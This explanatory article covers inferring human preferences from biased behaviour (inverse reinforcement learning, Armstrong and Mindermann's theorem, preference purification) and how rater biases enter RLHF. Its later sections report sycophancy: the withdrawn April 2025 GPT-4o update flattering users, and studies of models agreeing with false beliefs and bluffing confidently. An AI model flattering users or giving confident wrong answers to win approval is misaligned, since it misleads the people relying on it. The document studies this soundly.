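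Learning the planner worked modestly better on average than either fixed assumption. When people made no random errors, it did no better than assuming they were optimal, even though most of them were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. Learning helped most with hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. When some rewards were known, it scored 98.5% for naive discounters of this kind, compared with 77.3% for the noisily rational assumption.

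Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network in place of an exact calculation outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. For an optimal person, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learning methods about 87%. But the table supports this conclusion only for people who make no random errors. With random errors, the exact calculation scored far below the networks that learned the planner, because it didn't account for such errors. An exact calculation that did would have been a fairer comparison, but the published results don't include one.

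Applying this method to real people would be harder. Someone may overestimate how quickly she can write and underestimate how quickly she can cook, so the assumption that she plans the same way from one task to the next may hold only for very similar tasks. The program also had 8,000 examples of each simulated person's behaviour, far more than an assistant would probably have of one user's comparable decisions.

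### How much damage a small error can do

No model of human planning will be perfect, and even a slightly wrong model can lead an AI system to infer badly wrong rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of such actions, they can describe an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, except around the precise actions in the record. The rewards inferred from that record are then far from the person's true ones.

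Such a person is very unlikely to exist, and Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions, the average error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers that limit. The main condition is, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

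Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A program that assumed they were expert pilots would therefore misjudge where the pad was. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. A second program, trained to imitate all ten players, generated the behaviour used in this test, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for any one person.

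Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measured errors. Doubling every number in a reward function changes the numbers a lot but leaves the person's preferences the same. If all the numbers are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes them but reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving. On their scale, 0 means the rankings are the same and 1 means they are opposite.

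By this measure, even the smallest error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of the person's actions, removes any guarantee that the inferred rewards will be within 0.5 of the true ones. For example, suppose an action brings +9,000 now and −10,000 one step later. Someone who discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 is indifferent to it, because 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. Someone with γ = 0.91 values it at −100 and avoids it. An observer who wrongly assumes her γ is 0.9 has to explain her refusal by a dislike she doesn't have.

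Misjudging how random a person's choices are is comparatively harmless. An observer who assumes she is twice as sensitive to differences in value between options as she really is will infer differences half as large, but will still rank her preferences correctly.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Each experiment by Hong and colleagues had a single unknown number, such as the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, which rules out large rewards that nearly cancel each other. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and ask what an observer can guarantee in the worst case. A real user's wishes are more complicated than one number, but they are not arbitrary. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the true one remains.

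### When the right model is not enough

Even a perfect model of someone's bias may leave their preferences uncertain. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for hyperbolic discounters in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, a woman can buy a gym membership, which has a value of −1 to her, then exercise one step later (−16) and enjoy the benefit one step after that (30). She divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so she buys the membership. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

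Imagine a second woman who enjoys signing up, at +1, finds exercise slightly unpleasant, at −1, and gets no benefit from it. Buying the membership is worth 1 to her and exercising is worth −1, as for the first woman. If both are naive planners who make the same random errors, each buys a membership 73% of the time and, after buying one, exercises 27% of the time. An observer who knew precisely how they discount the future and watched them forever in this situation could not tell them apart.

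But the two women need opposite advice. Without discounting, buying the membership and exercising is worth 13 in total to the first woman, so she would benefit from encouragement. The second does best to sign up and go home. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment if an assistant uses the inferred rewards to plan with a different kind of discounting. An assistant would have to plan this way to help someone overcome her impatience.

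The observer can therefore infer that the doughnut-eater prefers salad only by assuming something about when each meal feels good or bad. Watching a person in several situations can narrow the possibilities. The observer may also learn more when the person can commit in advance, for example by ordering lunch the evening before.

Some recent work drops the assumption that the person stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning, whereas most earlier methods assume that behaviour is fixed. For example, a newcomer may eat doughnuts all week because she has not yet found the salad shop. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* allows the rewards themselves to change over time, as they might for someone who loses her taste for sugar.

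That paper also describes a shift towards finding every reward function that fits a person's behaviour instead of picking one. For the woman who keeps skipping the gym, these would include one where she wishes she exercised and one where she just liked signing up. An assistant that considered both would have a reason to ask her before booking a trainer or cancelling her membership.

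## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Shah and colleagues' program could learn how people plan only with an extra assumption about their wishes or their skill. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every such program needs an assumption of this kind. Any behaviour is consistent with any set of wishes if the observer can assume any level of skill in pursuing them.

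### Three explanations for eating cake

A woman who eats cake whenever she gets the chance may want the cake and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want to avoid it but choose as badly as possible. Or she may want nothing at all and eat it out of habit.

| Explanation | Score for eating | Score for leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake, chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
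| Wants to avoid cake, chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Wants nothing, acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Eats the cake whatever the scores |

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word policy for an account of what a person would do in every situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if the planner turns that reward function into exactly the policy the person follows. Each row of the table is a compatible pair.

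Watching the woman in new situations does not show which of the three explanations is right. If someone hides the cake, she looks for it. Someone who loves cake would do that, but so would someone who hates cake and always does what serves her worst, or someone who looks for cake out of habit. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she hated cake and always acted against her own wishes, she would say she loved it whenever that would get her more.

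Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning either are harmless, like the scale of the scores, or disappear once the observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer with even more information, who knows the woman's whole policy and can predict everything she will ever do. That observer still can't tell which row of the table is true.

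### The proof and what it costs

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the woman's actual policy. It returns the same behaviour whether the reward function describes someone who loves cake, hates cake or cares only about collecting stamps. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

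Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but the consequences for an assistant can be severe. An assistant's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have obtained for someone and the reward it did obtain. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

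Here π is the assistant's policy, π′ is any policy it could have followed and R is a reward function.

Suppose the assistant must order either cake or fruit for the woman, and one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Ordering the wrong one leaves her 2 below the best result, which is the largest possible regret. If the assistant tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, so the regret is 1 whichever she prefers. Ordering cake more often lowers the regret if she prefers cake and raises it by the same amount if she prefers fruit, so the two regrets always add up to 2 and at least one is 1 or more. The same reasoning applies to longer plans, because reversing every score turns the best result into the worst.

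This worst case does not imply that a real assistant would probably do so badly. It applies only while every reward function remains possible, so assuming that the strangest ones are false could improve the guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without further premises.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

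Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit their data, and they often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the idea that someone hates cake and unfailingly pursues it is not needlessly complicated, although it seems so, at least when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

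No compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the woman's whole policy, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function would turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. If the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, a program for any compatible pair must be at least about that long.

The three explanations in the table come very close to this limit, even when they cover everything the woman does. To write the habit explanation, a programmer takes the million-bit program, adds an instruction to ignore the scores, and sets every score to zero. To write the explanation that she always chooses well, the programmer scores whatever the policy does as 1 and everything else as 0, then adds a search for the highest score. Adding two minus signs turns this into the explanation that she always chooses badly.

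Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They reproduce the woman's behaviour perfectly but contain no useful information about her mistakes. Under one pair she never makes a mistake, and under another everything she does is a mistake. Under the habit explanation nothing matters to her, so nothing she does can be a mistake.

The trick with the minus signs also works on a sensible explanation. Suppose she likes cake, cares more about her health and sometimes gives in to temptation. Let p be the planner in this explanation and R the reward function, and define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then

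(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour. In the reversed explanation, she wants to ruin her health and usually fails. An assistant that accepted it would try to make her ill.

### How firm this part of the argument is

Unlike the first theorem, the argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest of all. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but that amount can be enormous.

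Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform a few basic operations, such as reversing signs and applying a planner to a reward function. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the highest score takes little more than a loop. This restriction implies that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that a reversed pair is about as simple as the original. But there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

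Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other may still differ greatly in initial probability. In a common version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability. If the minus signs took ten bits, the sensible explanation would start out about a thousand times as probable as its reverse. But which explanation is shorter also depends on the language. In a language whose basic search instruction finds the lowest score, the reversed planner might be shorter.

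The weakest step is the claim that a sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, arguing that a sensible pair has to specify how large each of a person's mistakes is. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would need the right strength for each product and each person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wishes from mistakes without finding one.

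These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the woman's policy is complicated too. The shortest program for her policy might combine wishes with flawed planning, since that may be roughly how she produces her behaviour. If so, a sensible pair would be about as short as any other, and Occam's razor might be enough to find it. Armstrong and Mindermann don't rule this out. But the shortest program might equally consist of memories, moods and habits, and someone would still have to decide which parts were wishes, because nothing in the program would mark them.

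Other measures of simplicity do not clearly solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the habit explanation as good as before, because its planner never has to look at the scores. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a programmer could build others that split the complexity evenly.

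### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The noisily rational model is one such assumption. It rules out the woman who always chooses as badly as possible, but it is too strong because it counts every regular bias as a preference. Another example is the ultimatum game test of whether a player would stand by her refusal after calming down. Using this test means assuming that her calm judgement should count for more than her angry one.

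Looking at how someone reaches a decision may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, as if he had that pair. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, which suggest she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests he will win. In this hand the two wishes are opposites, but both lead her to call.

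If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could look for her goal in the code. If the program estimated the odds from the cards and called when it expected to win, its goal would be money. It would be pursuing Bob instead if it estimated the odds from his manner and called when it expected to lose. This method works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. To do the same with a human brain, a scientist would first have to decide which brain activity counts as estimating the odds.

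Normative assumptions also determine whether we judge that someone has learned a new taste or been manipulated. Suppose the woman sees a series of advertisements and starts buying twice as much cake. She may have discovered that she likes it more than she thought, or the advertisements may have led her to act against her wishes. Both explanations fit her purchases, and a system that chose the advertisements could wrongly conclude that it was giving her what she wanted.

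A system that knew her true reward function would create a different danger. If she pursued her goals badly and the system cared only about achieving them, it would do better by taking her decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet include the value of deciding for oneself.

### Why more data would not be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in a post on the Alignment Forum. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine must find a reasonable approximation to what this person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem", and considers even this version far from solved.

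Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To run a company better than the best available manager, the machine would have to copy the manager's good decisions and correct the bad ones. Greater accuracy would not help distinguish them, because an accurate model predicts both. Centaur has the same limit, since its training did not identify which choices people would be better off changing.

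Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about errors are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people do fairly well and their mistakes are easy to describe. He doubts that they would work for designing a city. He also doubts that cognitive science will provide the answer. On the most principled account, the brain may be optimising for reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

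### Learning the assumptions from human text

People nevertheless seem to separate values from mistakes every day. If a man puts salt in his coffee and grimaces, everyone at the table knows he meant to add sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree on such judgements, and infer that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

Human text is full of these judgements, in apologies, advice columns and novels, so a language model may have learned many of the assumptions without anyone writing them down as rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with people in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment fits this idea. The theorem does not exclude this solution. A developer who trusts what people write about their mistakes is making a normative assumption, and probably a much better one than the assumption that everyone is noisily rational.

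People can agree and still be wrong. They tend to interpret other people's choices as more rational than they are, and they overlook some of their own biases. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, so most earlier writers would have assumed that the resulting choices reflected what people wanted. A model trained on their writing could learn to make the same assumption.

People also disagree, especially about difficult cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about choices like those of the money managers who violated the independence axiom. They disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a model can learn from text that salt in coffee is a mistake, but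 text contains several opinions about a contested choice, and the developer needs a further assumption about whose to accept.

### Whether there is a consistent chooser to find

All these proposals assume that the woman has a consistent set of wishes, even if it is hard to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise behavioural welfare economics, which tries to work out what is good for people whose choices conflict. Many economists in this field treat the conflicts as mistakes and try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues object that this method, called preference purification, assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without any evidence that such an agent exists.

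In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would accept for it. Others said how much money they would take instead of receiving the same mug. The median value was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second. Already owning a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from the students' answers whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

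Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They give him perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control but leave his feelings unchanged. He now knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front, and removing every flaw in his reasoning would leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

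The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a quantitative way to purify preferences. For example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the distorted decision weights with the true probabilities and removes loss aversion. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the same correction would reduce the value of a 5% chance of $100 from about $10 to about $3.30.

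Infante and colleagues reply that the people in such experiments have just read the correct probabilities, so it is unclear what error the correction removes. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices violated the independence axiom. He considered a third choice, asked himself what he preferred, and changed one of the first two. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they also see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

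Some mistakes are clear. A household that buys the same electricity at a higher price has almost certainly made one, because everyone agrees that the lower price is better. People don't agree on how to rank cake and fruit, so choosing one over the other doesn't show whether someone has made a mistake.

### Answers from behavioural welfare economics

The economist Douglas Bernheim agrees that true preferences are probably a fiction. He thinks people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice, and may weigh them differently next time. But he argues that economists can identify mistakes. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, when it contains pears. She has misunderstood what she will get, so an adviser can disregard her choice of box without questioning her taste in fruit.

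This definition avoids circular reasoning in which economists use true preferences to identify mistakes, then infer those preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. After setting aside choices based on misunderstandings, Bernheim ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone would accept $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, he concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

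By this rule, the woman who knows what cake is and always takes it is better off with cake. The rule avoids the limit set by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because Bernheim assumes that people try to benefit themselves when they choose. That is a normative assumption, and it excludes both the woman who wants to avoid cake and the one who wants nothing.

The rule is less useful for people who struggle with temptation. Under it, a smoker who understood the risks and never refused a cigarette would count as better off smoking, even if she wished every day that she could stop. If she refused some cigarettes, the rule would not determine whether she was better off smoking, so an assistant would have no guidance just when she might want its help.

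Other defenders of purification try to avoid assuming an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. But coherence alone doesn't determine whether to raise the lower price for the mug or reduce the higher one. Thoma (2021) considers the critique powerful and argues that accounts of this kind need new normative foundations to be even minimally plausible.

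In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden stands by the criticism and argues that people's opportunities matter more fundamentally than their welfare. On this view, a cafeteria should offer both cake and fruit and let Joe decide. The cafeteria then doesn't have to discover what he really wants, but somebody still has to put one of them at the front. An assistant that recommends products has the same problem, because it has to list one of them first.

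Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for methods like the doctor's. She needs consistent figures to choose a treatment, so she can tidy up the patient's answers without claiming to have discovered his hidden preferences. If he wakes up and objects, a doctor who believed she had found his true preferences might dismiss the objection as another mistake, but one who knew she had only tidied up his answers would have reason to reconsider the treatment.

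## How raters' biases enter a model trained on human feedback

A company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings assumes that the answer people rate more highly is the better one. The assumption often holds, but it fails when people like an answer for a bad reason. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

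### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means winning people's approval in ways the model's developers do not want. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

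OpenAI published two accounts of the cause. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second account, published on 2 May, is more detailed. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, how the model remembered users and how fresh its data was. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

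OpenAI first described the thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, then as something this update added. Both could be true if earlier models used the ratings in another way, but the company did not explain the difference.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this test was poorly suited to revealing a fault in those ratings.

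Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, to give expert impressions more weight, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training. The two accounts were written in the days after the withdrawal, too early to show whether these changes worked.

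The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with one change removed, which would have shown how much that change mattered. It also gave no figures for the weight of each reward signal, or for how much more often users approved of agreeable answers.

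### How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

The usual way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, summarise the steps. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by assuming that

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

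This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. With two options, it is the same as the noisily rational model. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, an algorithm trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose a user asks a difficult question. A hesitant correct answer is worth 1 to the user, and a confident wrong answer is worth 0. But confidence adds 1.5 to how good an answer seems to the raters.

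| Answer | Worth to the user | Added by confidence | Rater's impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant and correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Confident and correct | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If raters judged by worth alone, the hesitant correct answer would beat the confident wrong one in 73% of comparisons. Because they also favor confidence, the wrong answer wins σ(1.5 − 1) = σ(0.5), or about 62% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to score the wrong answer 0.5 higher than the correct one.

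Collecting more comparisons does not remove the raters' bias. With 100 comparisons, the wrong answer's share of wins would usually fall between 53% and 72%. With 10,000, it would usually fall between 61% and 63%, and the developer would be almost certain that raters prefer the wrong answer. Because they do prefer it, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices is a bad guide to what helps the user.

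Training can also turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of the last step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose the model originally gave the hesitant correct answer 80% of the time and the confident wrong one 20% of the time. If β is 0.1, the gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(5), about 148. The model would then give the wrong answer 97% of the time, although raters chose it only 62% of the time.

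The bias does less harm when the model knows the answer. A confident correct answer gets an impression score of 2.5, higher than either of the others, so training would favour it. When the model can offer only an honest guess or a confident mistake, training would favour the confident mistake.

A developer who knew that a confident tone added 1.5 to an answer's score could subtract it. But researchers can't tell from the comparisons alone whether raters enjoy a confident tone or mistake it for accuracy, because both explanations predict the same choices. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need outside evidence about which answers are correct.

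### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) first tested how five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta responded to pressure from users. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the results are consistent with feedback causing sycophancy, but the tests included no assistants trained without it for comparison.

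"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of human feedback that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model used these features to predict the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

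Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared replies that persuasively agreed with the user to corrections with and without an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

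These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose the wrong answer, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them. The experiment was close to a worst case, since the researchers had a model write 4,096 agreeable answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary answers would probably have fooled fewer raters.

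A biased reward model does not necessarily make a language model more sycophantic overall. When researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often than unselected ones. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback on their work. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so learning from text and example answers probably contributed too.

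Sharma and colleagues also found a way to reduce sycophancy without collecting new ratings. When they put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it, the model selected less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

Raters who favour agreement aren't necessarily biased, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when examining three datasets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. In the table, the remaining comparisons are ties.

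| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Much of this preference for agreement was justified. When a user made a valid factual claim, raters in the first two datasets favoured agreement by about 14 points. The datasets differ on the more worrying cases, in which the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

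Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. The Chatbot Arena result still suggests a bias in some groups of raters on some subjects. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so they couldn't measure how much sycophancy each would produce. Other things raters care about might outweigh a small preference in the data, or training might amplify it, as in the example of the confident wrong answer.

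### Does confidence hide errors?

The best direct evidence on how a confident tone affects raters comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers instructed language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, or to use simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, another marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

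Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers, and missed fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Complex language had no such effect on the number of errors crowdworkers reported.

The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so tone was not the only difference. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect assumed in the worked example, but provides no estimate of the effect's size to replace the invented 1.5.

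Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. Confidence may impress raters, or better answers may sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B for the same quality score. The two models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

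In a separate experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score far more than a factual error did. A model trained on such scores would learn that declining to answer is usually worse than getting a fact wrong, which would encourage it to bluff even if raters did not care about tone.

### AI raters and newer models

Developers also use AI systems as raters, which saves money but does not guarantee better judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write instructions for grading answers by values such as supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but for supportiveness Claude instructed the grader to mark down answers that challenged users and reward answers that "validate their views".

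The researchers chose 20 values and trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a grader that promoted either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily during training. The effect is small, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, some differences went the other way.

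Sycophancy persists in newer models, but much less in some than in others. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven families of models, which agreed with a user's simple statement of a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with prompts designed to invite sycophancy. The best model agreed inappropriately 0.18% of the time, and the worst 47.88%. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce a high rate, though the comparison doesn't show what the developers of the better models did differently.

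Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

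These results are relevant to OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed to sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The later experiment found an effect in every model, but it used invented users and single questions, so it can't show what happened in ChatGPT in April 2025.

### Training on approval with prospect theory

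Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different way to learn from people, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the founders of prospect theory. It borrows that theory's reference point. Raters only need to label each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than compare pairs of answers.

*SLIME* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

- for a desirable answer, λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (r − z)))
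- for an undesirable answer, λ_U × σ(β × (r − z))

Here r measures how much more likely the model is to write the answer than it was before training. The reference point z is an average of r over the answers the model might write. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

If λ_D and β are both 1, the quantity is 0.5 for a desirable answer at the reference point. Raising r by 2 reduces it to 0.12, and raising r by another 2 reduces it only to 0.02. Further gains matter less and less, as they do in prospect theory. A developer can imitate loss aversion by making λ_U larger than λ_D, but can also use these two weights to compensate for having many more examples of one kind. The method leaves out prospect theory's distorted decision weights because raters never see the probabilities of a model's answers.

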